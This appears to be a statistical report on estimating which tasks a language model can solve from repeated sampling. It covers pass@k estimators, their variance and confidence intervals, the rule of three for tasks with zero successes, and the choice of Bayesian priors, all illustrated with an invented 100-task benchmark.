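# Estimating which tasks a language model can solve from repeated sampling

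## Tasks, attempts and what counts as within reach

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so it may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Researchers therefore often use repeated sampling, which means giving a model many tries at a task and counting the task as solved if any of the answers is correct. A model can solve many more tasks this way. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's Codex-S model wrote a working program for 37.7% of 164 short Python problems with one try each, and for 77.5% with a hundred.

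We can only say which tasks a model can solve once we specify how many tries it gets. Estimating this from a limited number of tries is a statistical problem. It is closely related to a problem much older than language models, estimating how many animal species a survey has missed.

### The success probability

The sampling settings for a task are the prompt, the temperature (a number that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens), the tools the model may call, the scaffold (the program that runs the model and feeds results back to it) and the token limit. These settings stay fixed, and each complete answer the model produces under them is an attempt. An attempt can involve many steps. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) counts a whole multi-turn exchange between the model and its code-editing tools as one attempt on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of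 real software issues from GitHub. A checker marks each attempt correct or incorrect. The checker is usually a set of unit tests for a program, a proof-checking system such as Lean for a formal proof, or a comparison with the known answer for a numerical problem.

The success probability, p, is the chance that the checker marks one attempt at the task correct. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that p measures the task's difficulty relative to the agent and the checker under test. Changing either one may change p.

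The sampling settings matter just as much. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best score with one attempt per problem, and 0.8 gave the best score with a hundred. If attempts are independent, the hundred-attempt score depends only on each problem's probability of success per attempt, so at least some problems must have had a higher probability at 0.8, even though the average was higher at 0.2.

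### pass@k

If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen and colleagues made pass@k standard, crediting 2019 work by Kulal and colleagues. On three of their example problems, a 12-billion-parameter Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. It needs four attempts at the second problem for a better than even chance of solving it at least once. For the third, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (pass@100) is only 39%.

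The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that each attempt starts afresh. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption and lists what it rules out, such as a model that reflects on its earlier failures or repairs its code after seeing the test results. Such loops can still happen within an attempt, as long as nothing carries over to the next one.

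For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average of the tasks' own pass@k values, which is the expected solved fraction at k attempts. The averaging has to come last. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a case where the order matters a lot: Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from MATH, a set of competition-style word problems, 27% of the time. If every problem had p = 0.27, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. (In practice p is unknown too, and plugging an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate.)

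### Who picks the answer

Pass@k is based on a procedure called best-of-N, in which the system draws N answers, runs the checker on all of them and keeps one that passes. It succeeds if any of the answers is correct. When no checker is available, best-of-N refers to a different procedure, in which a reward model, a second network trained to score answers, rates all N and the system submits the one with the highest score. This succeeds only if at least one answer is correct and a correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

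Further attempts can't hurt when a checker selects the answer, but they can when a reward model does. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4 for wrong ones. A correct answer usually outscores a wrong one, so a second attempt helps. But as the number of attempts grows, the highest score rises roughly in proportion to the standard deviation, so it rises faster for wrong answers. Their formula for the crossover is the exponential of (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²), here exp(1/0.32), or about 23 attempts. This is only a rough estimate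 of the turning point. Well beyond it, the top score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer, and the success rate falls towards zero.

With more samples, simpler selectors tend to stop improving rather than get sharply worse. Iyengar reports that a majority vote over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stays near 43% on MATH while the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples reaches 98%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this difference the generation-verification gap, defined as pass@k minus the success rate of the selection method. No selection method can beat pass@k, because it can only choose from the answers sampled. From here on, "within reach" means within reach of a model that has a checker.

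### Reachable, solvable at all, reliable

People who say that a model "can" solve a task may mean any of three things, and whether the model qualifies can depend on the meaning, even at the same success probability p. Below is pass@k for three values of p, with the number of attempts needed to reach 50%.

| p | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | Attempts for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 |
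| 0.01 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% | 69 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 69,315 |

A task is reachable at budget k if its pass@k is at least some stated level, say 50%. The task with p = 0.01 is out of reach at one attempt but within reach at a hundred, while the one with p = 0.00001 is out of reach at all three budgets in the table. Once k is more than a handful, reaching the 50% level requires p to be at least about 0.69/k, so ten times as many attempts bring tasks with p about ten times lower within reach. The reachable frontier is the set of reachable tasks as a function of k. Tasks enter this set as k grows, and none leave.

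The reachable set differs from the solved fraction. If 100 tasks each have p = 0.001, each has a pass@100 of 9.5%. None is reachable at the 50% level with 100 attempts, but the model will probably solve about nine or ten of them, and chance determines which ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, also uses the phrase "reachable set", but it measures pass@256 averaged over problems, and an average doesn't show which tasks are in the set.

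**Is it solvable at all?** A task is solvable if p is above zero, as it is for all three tasks in the table. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability would solve every task with unlimited samples. Whether a real set-up meets that condition can depend on the sampling method. Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so p can be exactly zero for a task that plain sampling would eventually solve.

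A model can also have a positive p on a task without much skill. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a model on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, the model solved every problem, which the researchers attributed to the small range of answers. Saying that a task is solvable at all is therefore a weak claim, but it matters for estimating where the fraction of tasks solved would eventually level off.

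The natural measure of whether a model can solve a task reliably is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k for a single task. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced this measure as pass^k, for work such as customer service where succeeding once in ten attempts isn't useful. A task with p = 0.5 is reachable with a single attempt, but the model will solve it three times in a row only 12.5% of the time. Scores on *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of tasks for coding agents, also fall by a factor of two to three when all three trials must pass instead of at least one.

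Dragoi and colleagues use two imaginary models to separate reach from reliability. Model A has a success probability of p = 0.5 on every task, while Model B has p = 1 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the rest. With one attempt per task, both are expected to solve 50% of the tasks. With two, A is expected to solve 75% and B still 50%, and A will eventually solve every task given more attempts. But A succeeds at least 80% of the time on none of the tasks, while B does so on half of them.

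### What depends on the answer

The most common use of these estimates is deciding how many attempts to buy. Brown and colleagues found that, at 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for about $51. But if the share of tasks solved has stopped rising with more attempts, buying more wastes money.

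Whether a task is within reach also matters for training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in rewarded attempts, so if the checker supplies the reward and every attempt at a task fails, there is nothing correct to strengthen. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that a high pass@N means N samples will probably include a positive signal. With p = 0.01 and 16 attempts per task, the chance of at least one success is about 15%. These figures only indicate where training can get started. Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what the model can do after training.

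The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model cannot do something dangerous, with "success" now meaning that the model produces the harmful output. Suppose an attempt at some harmful request works with p = 0.00001. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it work at least once. If the public makes a million such attempts, about ten will work. Kazdan and colleagues point out this gap, noting that model providers serve hundreds of millions of users a day while evaluators can test only a small sample. Repeated failures in testing are evidence that p is small, but whether it is small enough depends on how many attempts the public will make.

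### Three meanings of "coverage"

Anyone who reads further in this literature will trip over one word. Brown and colleagues, and Iyengar after them, write "coverage" for the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves. In the statistics of species, sample coverage is I. J. Good's term for the share of total probability that belongs to species already seen. It can be close to 1 while many rare species remain unseen, because rare species carry little probability. And statisticians of every kind use the word for how often a confidence interval contains the true value, as in the discussion of "coverage error" in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021). An estimator of unseen species can involve the second and third meanings at once. (Dragoi and colleagues add Cover@τ, the share of tasks with p of at least τ, which is different again.)

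The rest of this report uses "solved fraction" for the first meaning of "coverage", "sample coverage" for the second and "interval coverage" for the third. It does not use "coverage" alone.

### A data set to work with

To illustrate the methods, this report uses an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, which a model attempts in 50 runs. Each run is one attempt at every task under the same sampling settings, so there are 5,000 attempts in all. The success counts are written Q0, Q1 and so on, where Q0 is the number of tasks the model solved in none of the runs and Q1 is the number it solved in exactly one.

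| Runs in which the model solved the task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 (Q0) | 40 |
| 1 (Q1) | 6 |
| 2 (Q2) | 4 |
| 3 (Q3) | 3 |
| 4 (Q4) | 2 |
| 5 (Q5) | 2 |
| 6 or more | 43 |

After 50 runs, the model has solved 60 of the 100 tasks at least once, a solved fraction of 0.60. It solved six of those 60 only once. Some of those six would still be unsolved if the runs had stopped earlier, which suggests that more runs would solve some of the remaining 40.

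Estimating which tasks a model can solve is like counting species. A task corresponds to a species, a run to a night's trapping, and a success to a sighting. Software testers have borrowed the same vocabulary. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing, in which a tester runs a program on many generated inputs, as species discovery, and estimates the number of undiscovered species from those found so far.

The ecologist and the software tester don't know what they have missed or how much of it there is, but on a benchmark we can read every unsolved task. There are 40 of them, so no estimate of further solvable tasks should exceed 40. We don't know how many of the 40 have a success probability p above zero, or how many of those a larger budget would bring within reach. When p = 0.01, the model still fails all 50 attempts about three times in five, so 50 failures can't distinguish such a task from one the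 model could never solve under these settings.

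## Estimating the solved fraction within the attempts made

A tester has to estimate pass@k for each task from the count of c successes in n attempts, because the tester cannot observe the task's success probability p directly.

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and record whether any succeeded. This estimate is correct on average, but Chen and colleagues point out that it can have high variance, since each task contributes a single yes or no. They instead made 200 attempts per task and used all of them to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

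### Counting subsets

Suppose a model attempts a task five times and succeeds twice, and we want pass@2. There are ten ways to choose two of the five attempts. Three of these pairs contain only failures and the other seven contain a success, so the estimate is 0.7. In general,

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. C(n − c, k) counts the subsets made up entirely of failures, and it is zero if there are fewer than k failures.

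This estimator is unbiased, meaning that if we repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true pass@k. Any k of the n attempts, chosen before looking at the results, are independent, so they include a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over all subsets of size k, so its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^k, even though the subsets overlap.

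Chen and colleagues prove this algebraically. For each possible number of successes c, they multiply the share of k-attempt subsets that contain only failures by the probability of getting c successes. Summing these products and cancelling factorials leaves (1 − p)^k times the total probability of all outcomes in the other n − k attempts, which is 1.

The binomial coefficients become enormous for n = 200, so in practice software multiplies c small factors instead:

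C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/n) × (1 − k/(n − 1)) × … × (1 − k/(n − c + 1)).

With one success there is one factor, and the estimate is simply k/n.

### Why not plug in the success rate?

Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average when k > 1 and 0 < p < 1. For example, a task with p = 0.5 has a true pass@2 of 0.75, but the estimate from two attempts averages 0.625.

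| Successes in 2 attempts | Chance of this result | Plug-in estimate | Subset estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because pass@k rises steeply at small p and then flattens, so overestimating p raises the estimate less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Another explanation is that plugging in c/n is equivalent to drawing k attempts with replacement from the n recorded. The same failure can be drawn twice, whereas a new attempt would have had another chance to succeed.

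The bias shrinks slowly as the number of attempts grows. For a task with p = 0.01, the true pass@100 is 63%, but the plug-in estimate averages about 47% with 100 attempts and about 60% with 500. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. So with the plug-in formula, a model can appear to improve just because someone sampled it more.

### From fifty runs to twenty-five

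In the invented benchmark, the model solved 60 of 100 tasks in 50 runs. How many would we expect it to solve in 25? A task that it solved in only one run has a 50% chance of dropping out when we keep a random 25 of the 50 runs. For tasks solved in two, three, four and five runs, the chances are 24%, 12%, 5% and 2.5%. Multiplying by the success counts gives the expected losses:

6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.245 + 3 × 0.117 + 2 × 0.055 + 2 × 0.025 ≈ 4.5 tasks.

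The 43 tasks with six or more successes add at most another 0.5. The expected number solved in 25 runs is therefore about 55, and doubling the runs from 25 to 50 brought in only about five more tasks. (The plug-in formula does badly here. For k = 50 it gives about 57 tasks, although the model solved 60 in those very runs.)

Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction. If one survey trapped animals for 50 nights and another for 25, comparing the raw species totals would favour the longer survey. They therefore estimate how many species would have been caught on a random 25 of the 50 nights, and compare that with the shorter survey's total. Benchmark results with different numbers of attempts per task need the same adjustment before they are compared.

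The method stops at k = n, because nobody can choose 51 runs from 50. A cleverer formula wouldn't help. The expected value of anything computed from c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k, so no estimator based on c alone is unbiased for k above n. Going further requires assumptions about how success probabilities are spread across tasks. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit such a model, but recommend the direct estimator whenever there are at least k attempts. Within that range, it was more accurate than their model in all six of their comparisons. (Their yardstick was the direct estimate from 80 attempts, which probably gave it some advantage.)

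### How noisy is the estimate?

For one task, the estimate varies from one set of n attempts to the next. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance by considering two randomly chosen subsets of size k. If the subsets share r attempts, their results are correlated, and averaging over the possible overlaps gives

variance = Σ (r = 1 to k) [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)].

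At k = 1 this reduces to p(1 − p)/n, the usual variance of a success rate. At k = n there is only one subset, so the variance is that of a single yes-or-no outcome, (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n). The table below shows the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, for a task with p = 0.02 and 50 attempts.

| k | True pass@k | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 points |
| 25 | 40% | 32 points |
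| 50 | 64% | 48 points |

Making more attempts than k greatly reduces the standard error of the pass@k estimate. For pass@25 on this task, the standard error is 49 points with 25 attempts, 32 with 50 and 22 with 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, a 2026 paper on diffusion language models, recommends making two to four times as many attempts as the largest k of interest, based on the worst case over all values of p. This rule seems sensible if that many attempts are feasible.

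*MaP* (2025), a framework for evaluating models during training, approximates the standard error of the pass@k estimate by multiplying the standard error of c/n by the slope of the pass@k curve, k(1 − p)^(k − 1). This works when n is much larger than k. In the example, it gives 30 percentage points at k = 25, where the exact figure is 32, and 37 at k = 50, where the exact figure is 48.

All these formulas need p, which is unknown, so testers substitute c/n. When c is zero the estimated standard error is then also zero, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't establish that p is zero. (Tasks with no successes need a method of their own.)

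When a task is attempted n = 50 times, its whole curve of estimated pass@k, for k from 1 to 50, depends on the single number c, the count of successes. With p = 0.02, the model has a 36% chance of failing all 50 attempts, which makes the curve flat at zero. It has a 37% chance of succeeding exactly once, which makes the curve a straight line from 2% up to 100%. One more or one fewer success shifts the estimates at nearly every k together, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. The same applies to a benchmark's average curve, which depends only on the success counts. Kazdan and colleagues object to fitting an ordinary regression line through the points because the points are not independent and their variances differ.

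### The same tasks or new ones

An error bar on a solved fraction can show either how much the result would change if the model attempted the same tasks again, or how much it would change if the tasks were also replaced with others of the same kind.

Milletarì and Kundu's framework separates the two. Suppose a benchmark has M tasks, drawn independently from some larger population, and let τ² be the variance of p across that population. The variance of the average success rate is

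[τ² + average of p(1 − p)/n] / M.

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding attempts per task shrinks only the second. If we care only about the tasks in the benchmark, the first term disappears, and enough attempts can make the error as small as we like. The same split applies to pass@k, with each task's pass@k in place of its p.

They illustrate this by simulating 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 0.4825. Its standard error as an estimate for the whole population of tasks was 0.073, whereas the randomness of the attempts alone would give only 0.020. Treating all 400 attempts as if each came from a separate task gave 0.025, about a third of the correct 0.073. This mistake gets worse with more attempts per task, because the pooled figure keeps shrinking while the benchmark still has only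 20 tasks.

For the invented benchmark, the solved fraction of 0.60 has a standard error of about 4.9 points if the 100 tasks stand for a larger population. If we care only about these 100 tasks, substituting c/n gives about 1.4 points. That is probably too low, because it assumes another 50 runs would solve none of the 40 unsolved tasks. Even so, most of the uncertainty in the larger figure comes from the choice of tasks. The smaller standard error is appropriate for a claim about how many of these 100 tasks the model can solve in 50 runs, and the larger one for a claim about the percentage of similar tasks it can solve.

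Some published error bars cover both the choice of tasks and the randomness of the attempts, while others cover only the attempts. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) computes pass@k for each task and takes the standard error across tasks, which covers both. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks. For average success rates, it repeatedly resamples whole tasks, keeping all 20 attempts at each. This also covers both sources of uncertainty, so a separate term for the attempts would count their randomness twice. The margins in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* cover only the randomness of the attempts. They are at most 1.4 or 2.0 points, depending on the setting, on 974 short programming problems, and would be too narrow for programming problems in general.

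No error bar corrects for a badly chosen set of tasks. The larger error bar assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest, but benchmark designers often pick tasks deliberately or write several on the same theme.

### Small benchmarks and scores near 0 or 1

The usual 95% error bar is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that many benchmarks are too small for this approximation.

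The failure is easiest to see at the extremes. If a model solves all 20 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 20 tasks leave no uncertainty. If it solves 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids both problems by including the true rates that are compatible with the result, using the standard error that each rate would imply. It runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and from 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20.

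The problem also affects scores that aren't perfect. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true success rates, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller benchmarks. Intervals built by resampling the questions also did badly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one based on a beta distribution.

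The Wilson interval applies directly to the solved fraction at k = n, where each task counts as either solved or unsolved. For 60 solved tasks out of 100, it gives 50% to 69%, almost the same as the normal interval, because 0.60 is far from either end. For k below n, each task contributes a fraction, so the Wilson formula no longer applies. Resampling whole tasks is the obvious alternative, but Bowyer and colleagues' results suggest treating it with caution when there are only a few dozen tasks.

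A fitted model can also give intervals, but they can be very wide. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, Tironi and colleagues obtained intervals 25 to 30 points wide from five attempts per problem. For all 20 models, the interval contained the value from 80 attempts. This is a weak test because the intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of problems, but the 80-attempt values came from the same 30 problems.

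### Does pass@k need replacing?

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose ranking models by a Bayesian estimate of their average success probability instead of pass@k. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every success probability as equally likely before the first attempt. After c successes in n attempts, the estimate for a task is (c + 1)/(n + 2), and the model's score is the average over tasks. This ranks models in exactly the same order as their plain success rates. The method adds an uncertainty estimate that stays above zero when every attempt fails, and a rule against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. The estimate covers uncertainty from the limited number of attempts but not from the choice of tasks, since the score is an average over a fixed set.

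The Bayesian score was tested on 11 models and four mathematics competitions by counting the trials needed before the model ranking matched the 80-trial ranking and stayed there. On HMMT 2025, the Bayesian score needed 44.2 trials on average, against about 69.5 for pass@k with k of 2, 4 or 8. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On the two AIME competitions, the pass@k rankings often did not stabilize.

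However, the 80-trial ranking was based on average success rate, so the test favours a score that measures the same thing. Dragoi and colleagues' imaginary Models A and B have the same average success rate, so the Bayesian score converges to a tie, while pass@2 correctly puts A ahead. Hariri and colleagues make a good case against using pass@k to rank models by typical performance from a small number of trials, but they don't show that anything can replace it for measuring what a model can solve with many attempts.

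Another objection to pass@k was that its variance had no closed form. Milletarì and Kundu's formula removes that objection, and their framework keeps both measures. They applied it to Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning, on about 500 Thinkingbox tasks in five business settings. Training raised the average success rate in every setting, by between 3.9 and 14.5 points, with standard errors of about one point. But at k = 5 and k = 20, the 95% intervals for the overall difference in pass@k included zero. Training most likely made the model mainly more consistent on tasks it could already solve, though these intervals don't rule out a modest increase in the number of tasks it can solve.

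The Bayesian approach can also use earlier results as the prior, for example those from an older version of the model. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, this improved rankings when the new model had few trials. With 16 old trials per question, it made rankings worse once the new model had more data. Even the uniform prior affects the estimate for a task the model has never solved. After 50 failures, the formula gives a success probability of 1/52, or 1.9%, whether the task is hard for the model or impossible for it.

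## What zero successes show about a task

The model failed all 50 attempts at each of the 40 unsolved tasks in the invented benchmark. If p were 0.5, 50 straight failures would have a chance of less than one in a thousand trillion, but at p = 0.01 they would be more likely than not. The failures therefore rule out large values of p but not small ones, and we can calculate roughly how large p could still be.

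### The bound and the rule of three

The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. It reaches 5% when

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When a model fails all n attempts at a task, the zero-success bound is the largest success probability p for which n straight failures would happen at least 5% of the time. It is a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on p. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) derives it as a special case of the 1934 Clopper–Pearson limits. That method keeps every p for which the chance of as few successes as were observed, or fewer, is more than 5%.

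An approximation makes p easy to calculate mentally. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives ln(1 − p) ≈ −3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failures (n) | Exact one-sided bound | 3/n | Exact two-sided limit | 3.69/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% | 36.9% |
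| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.368% | 0.369% |

The two-sided limit allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the interval, which raises the 3 to 3.69, the figure in *Example 10.8*, a blog post on statistical software. With no successes, the lower end is zero, so the one-sided bound is usually the sensible choice. But if a tester reports two-sided intervals for the solved tasks, switching to the one-sided bound after seeing that a task has no successes can push the error rate above 5%.

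The rule of three always overestimates the bound, by a lot when n is small. In *Letters to the Editor* (2002), Browne calculates that it is at least 20% too high for fewer than nine attempts and 7.8% too high for 20. He proposes 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more attempts. He also gives the exact formula as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), an error that Winkler corrects in a reply. With 50 attempts, the wrong formula gives a bound of 0.1% instead of 5.8%.

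The same equation, solved for n, gives the number of attempts a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

This comes to 29 attempts for p = 0.1, 299 for p = 0.01 and 2,995 for p = 0.001. Scholz uses the rule to plan tests. To show that p is below 0.001, a tester should make 3,000 attempts, all of which must fail. This plan is reasonable only if p is well below 0.001. If p is 0.0005, the chance of 3,000 straight failures is only 22%, and even at 0.0001 it is 74%. One success raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs more attempts to make the same claim.

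The rule became popular through medicine. In 1981, Louis published a paper in *The American Statistician* on confidence limits after no successes, and two years later Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their main example, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compares two contrast agents for X-ray imaging. The established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. The bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of no reactions among 167 patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged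 surgeons to remember 3/n whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

### What n failures say about k more attempts

Pass@k rises with p, so an upper bound on p is also an upper bound on pass@k, at the same confidence. Substituting the zero-success bound into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives

upper bound on pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Further attempts (k) | Upper bound on the chance of a success |
|---|---|
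| n/100 | 3% |
| n/10 | 26% |
| n/4 | 53% |
| n/2 | 78% |
| n | 95% |

How much n failures reveal about the next k attempts depends only on the ratio of k to n. A thousand failures give almost no information about the next thousand attempts, just as ten failures give almost none about the next ten. The n failures do give quite a lot of information about a budget of n/100 attempts, but a tester who has already made n attempts seldom needs it.

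The bound falls below one half only when k is less than about 0.23n. With a 50% threshold, a tester who sees 50 failures in a row can conclude with 95% confidence that a task is out of reach at budgets of up to 11 attempts, but can't conclude this for 12 or more. To conclude it for 100 attempts, the tester needs 433 failures in a row.

If all 1,000 attempts at a harmful request fail in a safety test, the success rate p could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate about 3,000 of a million public attempts would work. A tester would need about three million failures and no successes to lower the upper bound on p to one expected success per million attempts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If attempts tend to fail together, n failures provide less evidence than n independent failures would.

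### Adding a prior

A confidence bound separates the values of p that would make the observed results surprising from those that wouldn't. It doesn't give the probability that p is below 1%, or that the next 50 attempts will include a success. Calculating either probability requires a prior, a probability distribution for p before the first attempt.

The usual prior is a beta distribution, whose parameters a and b act like counts of earlier successes and failures. After n new failures, b becomes b + n and a stays the same. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), there is then a 95% probability that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or about 3/(n + 1), a formula that Jovanovic and Levy published in 1997. For 50 failures this is 5.7%, nearly the same as the confidence bound.

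That agreement is partly luck. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, is just as standard, and statisticians like it because the conclusions don't depend on whether they describe the unknown as p or as, say, the odds. It gives an upper limit of about 1.9/n, or 3.8% after 50 failures. Winkler and colleagues show that the limit can be made as small as one likes by shrinking a and b together towards zero. Every prior in this series is symmetric around one half and has been called noninformative, but when there are no successes, the limit depends largely on which prior is chosen. The objection to the Jeffreys prior is that its density is infinite at p = 0, so it favours values near zero, which the failures already favour.

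Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen examined the choice of prior for the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), they found that, among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with 3/n. The confidence bound is similarly unusual among non-Bayesian methods, since none of the other popular ones leads to 3/n.

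The differences grow when we predict the results of further attempts. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next k attempts all fail, after n failures, is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This is about one half when k = n, so after 50 failures the prior gives a 49.5% chance of at least one success in 50 more attempts. That seems far too high for a task that might be impossible.

Some tasks really are impossible. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite an estimate that 10–40% of the problems in another mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, can't be solved, because the object they ask for may not exist. No beta prior gives any probability to p being exactly zero, so we have to add it as a separate lump. If the lump has weight w before testing, then after n failures its weight is

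w / [w + (1 − w) × L],

where L is the chance of n straight failures averaged over the rest of the prior. The table compares six priors after the same 50 failures. The "low" prior has a = 1 and b = 99, so its average p is 1%.

| Prior | 95% upper limit on p | Chance of a success in the next 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.7% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 3.8% | 29% |
| Low | 2.0% | 25% |
| 10% at zero, the rest uniform | 2.1% | 7% |
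| 40% at zero, the rest low | 1.5% | 13% |
| 40% at zero, the rest uniform | 0 | 1.4% |

The chance of a further success ranges from 1.4% to 50%, depending only on the prior. In the last row, the lump at p = 0 holds 97% of the probability after testing, so the 95% limit is exactly zero. Under the uniform part of the prior, most solvable tasks are fairly easy and 50 straight failures have a chance of only 1 in 51, so nearly all the probability moves to the lump. Under the low prior, such failures happen two times in three, so the lump grows only from 40% to 50%. How hard we expect the solvable tasks to be therefore matters as much as how many tasks we expect to be impossible. No number of failures can prove a task impossible, because the weight on p = 0 never reaches 100% unless it started there.

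The 3 in 3/n is an upper limit on the average number of successes in the next n attempts, and Tuyl and colleagues also correct the mistake of reading it as a limit on the actual number. The actual number varies around the average, so its limit has to account for that variation as well as uncertainty about the success rate. Under the uniform prior, for large n, the chance of at most three successes is about 94%, so the 95% limit is four.

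### How informative should the prior be?

Winkler and colleagues conclude that we should base the prior on what we know instead of looking for a neutral one. For the new contrast agent, they choose a prior with a mean risk of 0.15%, equal to the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 meets both conditions. After 167 patients with no reaction, this prior gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

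The general advice is good, but the example is less reassuring than they suggest. Because a is so small, the prior puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million, an assumption few doctors would accept for a new drug. The estimated risk therefore falls to 0.022%, a seventh of the old agent's, after a result that would be 78% likely if the two agents were equally risky. The prior was based on reasonable statements about the average risk and the upper end, but its lower end came only from the formula, and the lower end determines the estimate after zero events.

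A better argument against treating the upper bound as a cautious estimate comes from the case of Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 on the test's false-positive rate. Using that bound as the rate gives the baby about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using the average from a prior based on expert advice gives about 5%. The upper bound is not cautious here because it makes the disorder look less likely.

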